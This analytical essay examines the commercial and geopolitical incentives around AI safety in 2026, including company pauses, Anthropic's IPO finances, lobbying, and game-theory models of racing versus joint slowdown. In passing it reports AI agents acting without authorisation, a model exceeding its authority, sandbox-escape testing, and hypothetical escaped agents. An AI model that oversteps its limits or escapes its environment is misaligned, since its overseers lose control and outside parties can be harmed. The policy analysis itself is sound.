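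During the September pause, OpenAI also set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and in 11 days they found several previously unknown flaws. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reported further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, though they may have found them before the restart. A decision-maker with no stake in the outcome might have waited for their results before resuming training.

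The future of the rule that worked is also unclear. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company says it needs a broader approach that covers training as well as release, so the new version could be stricter. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

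### The money at stake

The best figures come from Anthropic, because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Private investors, including Nvidia and Google's parent company, put in another $26 billion (Mint, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*).

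The figures differ in reliability:

- **Revenue.** Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, takes this from the company's filing with the American securities regulator. It is the most reliable figure, since misleading investors in such a filing is illegal.
- **Annualised revenue.** The filings also put this at $81 billion on 31 October. That is a projection of recent sales over a whole year, and it would prove too high if customers left.
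- **Market value.** Reports of a $2 trillion company used the opening price of $111.50 a share. The shares closed at $97.17, which values the company at roughly $1.8 trillion. This figure changes every trading day.
- **Losses.** Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) explains that $94.3 billion of it reflects changes in the value of financing agreements. The operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter says more about the business. It was about 3% of revenue.
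- **Commitments.** Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within 12 months.

The spending commitments may matter most for safety. They equal 11 years of revenue at the October rate, so Anthropic can pay for them only if it keeps growing. A long delay to a model might leave it unable to pay its suppliers, while a company without these commitments could delay and just earn less for a while. The money Anthropic has just raised protects it for now.

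By a rough calculation, holding back new models for six weeks could cost Anthropic more than $1 billion a month in revenue. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, so if the delay postponed all growth by six weeks, annualised revenue would be about $14 billion lower than without the delay. The real loss would probably be smaller, because existing models would keep attracting customers.

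On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Investors have therefore been warned of possible delays, which may make a future pause easier to defend. But the promise includes no conditions that an outsider could check, and Anthropic had withdrawn a more specific promise nine months earlier.

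### Why the companies stopped

People who trust the companies' leaders see the pauses as evidence of conscience. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" about safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence, because a company worried about its image would make them too. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence if the company was right that no incident prompted it.

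Fear of lawsuits could also explain a good deal. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk and then relaxes its precautions would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. Blaming a rival might not help either. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Some courts would hold every mine owner liable, even though no single owner could have prevented the illness.

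Regulators seem to have had less to do with the delay, at least in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of it, which suggests that nobody had ordered it. State law may have had some influence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The embarrassment would hurt companies of this size more than the fine. Because the law holds companies to their own frameworks, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

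A company planning to list its shares has a reason to be careful, since a scandal in the months before the listing could lower the price or stop the sale. Anthropic's pauses are consistent with this, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to list as well. After listing, companies could instead face pressure to move faster, because shareholders would see the cost of every delay in the quarterly results.

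A more ordinary explanation is that an AI that exceeds its authority is a bad product. If OpenAI's description of GPT-6.1 Astra is right, the company would have had reason to withhold the model even if it cared only about sales.

Several of these motives probably worked together, but each would lead companies to behave differently. If lawsuits are the main concern, companies will be more careful about harm to people who could sue, such as the owners of hacked computers, than about hidden misalignment in a system that has not yet hurt anyone. If Anthropic was cautious because of the share sale, it should become less cautious now that it has listed. A company acting from conscience would sometimes pause without an incident or publicity, even while its rivals carried on.

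Most of the known cases don't show which of these predictions is right. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, the companies announced their pauses publicly, and the two main rivals slowed down in the same few months. By 1 December, Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks. Minutes of the meetings at which executives decided to pause would be much better evidence, and the lawsuits might eventually make some public.

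### Politicians and lobbyists

Governments could make companies pay for the risks they impose on others, but politicians have personal interests too. The benefits of an AI boom, such as rising share prices and new weapons, arrive while a president is in office. A catastrophe might come later, and a successor would get the blame.

The Trump administration has refused to slow AI down. In September 2026 the president vowed never to "stifle" the technology and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Leading executives had already called for caution, so some of the companies were asking for more restraint than the government wanted to impose. This differs from how premise 3 is often described, with greedy companies and a government that fails to restrain them.

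On 29 September the president and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit quoted the president as calling it "morally binding". It could still have some indirect effect, because an auditor's warning that a company ignored would help anyone who later sued the company. But the main incentive is unchanged, because a company that breaks the accord keeps whatever it gains.

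Companies and investors have also spent heavily to influence the law. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against regulation they considered excessive. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

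OpenAI's public position has since moved towards regulation. In September 2026 it argued that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" and asked for common international standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. On 1 December InfoCom reported a proposal by Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They explained that OpenAI must make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Amodei had presented his own legislative proposals a few hours earlier.

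A company can oppose one set of rules and ask for another without contradicting itself. For example, it may prefer one national standard because that is easier to follow than 50 state laws. The details of a proposal are therefore more informative than general support for regulation. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. It would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and Pachocki concedes that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some kinds of improvement.

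Support for regulation can be self-interested too. Critics have accused the leading companies of slowing AI progress to protect their market position. They may have a point, since large companies can afford auditors and safety reviews more easily than small ones. But a rule can still protect the public when companies support it out of self-interest.

### Airlines and nuclear power stations

The AI industry is too young to show whether financial pressure causes accidents, but economists have studied the question in older industries where disasters are also a risk.

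Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and safety records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the connection was strongest for the smaller airlines. A struggling airline may save money on maintenance and training, where passengers can't see the difference. But poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the result doesn't prove that a shortage of money made airlines less safe.

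Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) comes closer to an experiment, because it compares changes in safety at nuclear reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at reactors that weren't. After many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to neglect safety for profit. Hausman found that safety did not get worse after the sales, and that by some measures it improved.

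A stronger profit motive therefore doesn't always make a dangerous industry less safe. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is offline, so its owner has a commercial interest in preventing faults that would shut it down. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also served its commercial interest if customers would have rejected the model.

The comparison with AI is weakest for catastrophic risks. Nuclear operators have to satisfy a regulator that stations inspectors at their plants and can shut a reactor down, while the White House accord relies on the companies' goodwill. Engineers also understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how a superintelligence would fail. Both studies measured events common enough to count, such as minor faults and aircraft accidents, so they can't show how profit affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened.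 Unlike self-improving AI, aircraft and reactors don't design their own successors, so a missed fault in one can't corrupt the next generation.

Rose's result suggests looking at companies in financial trouble rather than those merely eager for profit. The pauses of 2026 came when Anthropic's revenue was growing thirteenfold and investors were competing to buy its shares, so caution was unusually easy. Moran reports that enthusiasm for AI shares had cooled somewhat by November, amid worries about spending and weaker demand. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and is losing customers to a faster rival would find it much harder to stop for six weeks.

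## Whether rivals do better by racing or by slowing down together

A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence may decide that it is safest to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and fears that an authoritarian state could use it to make its rule permanent. He also thinks that a lead would make the technology safer, because a country far ahead could give up part of its lead to spend extra months on alignment, then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime.

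Aschenbrenner accepts that careful work takes time, but he thinks a country has to gain that time by getting ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view but sets out more arguments for it. One is that if AGI can cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. Another is that slowing down may do little for alignment if research on it depends on powerful systems.

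Even a government that cares only about survival could decide to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they should build their own. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, the same leaders would do better to hold back.

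### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Critics of racing reply that it could bring on each of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues distinguish.

A country that starts a race may be overtaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. If Chinese spies can steal the best American systems, American spending helps China too, and the United States can't use its lead to take more time on safety. The lead might also have to be very large, because an AI that could overpower today's armies might not overpower a rival whose AI is only slightly weaker.

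A large lead could provoke a war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman think a race could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- **The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do.** But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
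- **The rival doesn't know how far the project has got.** This is unlikely, because a project of that size needs enormous amounts of electricity and equipment.
- **The rival thinks it can win.** But then the race is close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

The large lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety would give China the strongest reason to attack, which is a serious problem for his plan.

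Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a state seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Fast self-improvement would therefore increase the risk of war as well as accidents.

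Racing also makes loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. But rapid improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers would have less time to work with each system before the next replaced it. They also argue that tests for dangerous behaviour lose most of their value if competition keeps developers from stopping when a system fails one.

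Solving alignment would not remove the other dangers of a race. In particular, whoever controlled an American superintelligence could use it against Americans.

These replies work best against people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects only a large advantage has less reason to fear war, but also less reason to fear coming second.

### When racing pays

In a simple model, the best choice depends on the size of these dangers. Two countries each decide whether to race or slow down. Winning is worth 1 to a country, a rival's win is worth *L*, and a joint slowdown is worth *C* to each. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and its probability is *p* if both race and *q* if only one does. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone always wins, and two racing countries are equally likely to win.

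The payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | *C* | (1 − *q*) × *L* |
| **It races** | 1 − *q* | (1 − *p*) × (1 + *L*)/2 |

The next table uses invented numbers, with *C* at 0.8 throughout.

| Assumptions | Both slow down | It races alone | Both race | It slows down alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger: *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.27 | Race, whatever the rival does |
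| High danger: *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3, *L* = 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.21 | Do the same as the rival |
| High danger, bearable defeat: *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3, *L* = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.56 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

When the danger is moderate, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets a payoff of 0.455 instead of the 0.8 it would get if both slowed down. A promise to slow down isn't enough, because each country would gain by breaking it.

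With high danger, it becomes a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Neither country wants to race against a rival that slows down, but neither wants to be the only one to slow down. If *r* is the probability that the rival slows down, a country should slow down when

0.8*r* + 0.21(1 − *r*) > 0.7*r* + 0.325(1 − *r*),

which means when *r* is above about 53%.

If defeat is also bearable, a country should slow down even when its rival races. Joining the race would raise the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 50%, and sharing in the rival's success is worth nearly as much as winning.

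Other numbers produce a game of chicken. If *p* were 0.6 in the first row, a country would want to race against a cautious rival but slow down against a reckless one. Each would then gain by convincing the other that it will never stop, perhaps by removing its own ability to stop.

Faster self-improvement could shift the best choice towards either racing or slowing down. It probably raises *p* and *q*, which favours slowing down. But if it gives the winner a decisive advantage, it also lowers *L*, which makes slowing down alone a worse choice.

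### How researchers fill in the table

Advocates of racing usually assume that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds this assumption in the common argument that if we don't build advanced AI, somebody worse will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a table that these advocates might accept and change it step by step:

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
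|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Allow for the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Allowing for the dangers makes a joint race worse but doesn't remove the reason to race. Only the last change makes each country strictly prefer to hold back when the other does. It is also the most debatable, because it includes the benefits of a successful agreement before anyone has shown that the countries can reach one. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than defeat, and including it would strengthen their case.

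They warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, but the sizes also matter to a country that is unsure what its rival will do. With the numbers in their final table, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 33% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a joint race and 0 to holding back alone, which lowers the threshold to 11%. People can therefore agree that the race is a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether there is enough trust to stop it.

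In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, leave open which type of game the rivals are playing. In their model, two countries choose between ordinary and accelerated development, and one of them eventually builds AGI whatever they choose. The first to build it receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both payoffs by *c*. A country that develops at the ordinary pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

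Against a rival that doesn't accelerate, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It therefore pays if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the left side equals 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1, but they can keep to the ordinary pace if *c* is 3 and each trusts the other.

In this model, a country should accelerate if its rival does, however large *c* is. Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, holding back alone prevents nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. That assumption seems more realistic for loss of control, since two hurried projects have more chances to fail than one.

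They also consider countries that earn ordinary returns from AI every year until AGI arrives. In the example where *c* is 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, both countries can keep to the ordinary pace as long as it earns each of them at least 0.11 a year more than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn them at least 1 a year more. Rapid self-improvement makes restraint harder to sustain because it leaves fewer years in which to earn the higher returns from restraint. Restraint may not bring higher returns at all, since companies can often earn more by releasing better systems sooner.

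*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds unequal rivals. Its model sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. The results include the three patterns in the invented example and a fourth, "subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races to catch up. Many Americans fear this would happen if their country slowed down. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, acknowledges that a moratorium currently looks possible only under limited conditions. Those conditions become less strict if winning brings a smaller advantage or if the rivals are less certain who would win. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that growing risks from misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

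A government cannot use any of these models to determine which row of the table it is in. The models do show that the slogan "we must race because they will" leaves out how dangerous the race is and how bad losing would be.

### Is China racing?

The case for racing also assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first, or soon will be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds no support for it in China's public statements or in what is known about its investment. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

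Self-interest may help explain why the story spread. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can use a foreign threat to argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated what an enemy was doing. Some people who tell the story probably believe it.

Neither the United States nor China has behaved as if it were in an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to download. The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China, with conditions.

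The best-known evidence on the other side is a roadmap towards superintelligence from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced the plan in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited it as a reason not to stop American development.

Alibaba's plan shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state is racing to build it. That may not be very reassuring, because American companies also compete without a government programme, and a secret state project would leave little public evidence. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts are a good reason not to treat a Chinese race as fact, especially since an American race could prompt China to race.

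The choice between racing and slowing down, though, depends more on what China would do if the United States slowed down. China's present conduct is only indirect evidence of that, because a country that isn't racing now might accept a joint limit, or it might speed up if it saw a chance to take the lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes another way to stop a race, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would derail the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. Each state would know this in advance, so none would try.

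The threat of sabotage can work even if sabotage isn't certain. In the moderate-danger case above, racing alone is worth 0.9 and a joint slowdown 0.8. If a sabotaged project would leave its owner with 0.5, a chance of sabotage above 25% would make racing alone worse than slowing down together. Because the threat doesn't depend on goodwill, it could work between governments that would never trust each other's promises.

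But sabotage has to remain possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the leading projects to improve their security, perhaps by having AI systems repair weaknesses in their software. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage in wartime. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that mutual sabotage would probably fail.

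The rivals must also agree on what would trigger an attack. A state could wrongly believe that a data centre was training a forbidden system and bomb it, or fail to realise that its own project had crossed the line. Self-improvement makes the line especially hard to draw. An intelligence explosion driven by software could begin in a data centre that had been operating for years, with no new building or unusual delivery of chips to warn rivals. If they noticed it late, they would have only weeks to decide whether to risk a war.

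Deterrence might also make misaligned AI more dangerous, because states that expect attacks have a reason to train their systems to outwit and overpower opponents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence might delay dangerous systems, but not permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually allow states to build them without large data centres.

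### Appeals for a joint slowdown

People have been asking for a joint slowdown since well before AI companies automated much of their research. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed its open letter, but the leading companies carried on. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans wanted developers to wait until superintelligence was demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", which is an argument for including China in any limit.

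More recent appeals include the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

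Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Axios reported that President Trump rejected guardrails for AI and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president.

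The companies agreed most readily on outside evaluators because a company can admit them on its own without falling far behind. Coordinating the pace of progress requires rivals to cooperate, and companies that agreed between themselves to delay products might break competition law, so they may need the government's permission. Evaluators could make a later agreement to slow down easier, because companies would have better evidence about whether their rivals were keeping to it.

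Chan and colleagues, whose paper followed about two weeks later, also want governments to act before anyone can be sure of the danger. This can make sense under the invented numbers. If a government gives even odds to the moderate-danger and high-danger cases, *q* averages 0.2, so racing alone is worth 0.8, the same as a joint slowdown. A government that thinks high danger is even slightly more likely than moderate danger should therefore slow down if its rival does too.

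The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but the arrangements they have announced don't limit what either country may build. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Even without such limits, the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if escaped AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other and the attack looked like a military operation.

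### What inspectors would have to detect

Reliable inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement to slow down in a trust dilemma, where each country wants to slow down once it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so the agreement would also need penalties, such as severe economic sanctions, that are large enough to outweigh the gains from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for penalties that would be likely to work.

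Inspectors could start with the hardware, because the largest AI projects need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Past agreements on dangerous technologies have worked best under those conditions.

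A secret government project might fit that description, but an AI company improving its own software fits it much less well. The same data centre can serve customers in the morning and run thousands of AIs doing research in the afternoon. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were. They might need information that companies want to keep from competitors and governments from foreign spies. Inspections that revealed too much could help a rival catch up, so researchers are looking for methods that confirm compliance and disclose little else.

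Better software also weakens any fixed limit on hardware over time. Suppose a dangerous system currently requires 100,000 chips, and the computing power needed for the same performance falls threefold each year, as it has recently. After five years, about 400 chips would be enough. If automated research halved the requirement every month, it would fall that far in about eight months. Inspectors would then have to find a few ordinary-looking racks instead of a building full of chips, which is much harder.

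A lasting agreement would therefore have to restrict software research or keep lowering its limit on computing power. Neither would be easy to enforce, because researchers can carry ideas in their heads and copy a program in seconds, and a steadily falling limit would eventually affect universities and ordinary businesses.

How soon this problem arises depends on whether AI research needs large experiments. If it does, limits on computing power would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, and inspectors could look for the experiments. If AI researchers can make most of their discoveries with small tests, a hidden project could keep improving its algorithms. The computing bottleneck that might prevent an intelligence explosion would also make an agreement easier to verify.

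Some measures don't need inspectors. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In the payoff table, such defences would raise *L*, because a rival's win would do less harm.

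Rivals could also share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want Soviet weapons to go off by accident. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods too, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect, because better alignment can make an AI system more useful to the state that owns it, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. Shared methods help only if developers take the time to use them.
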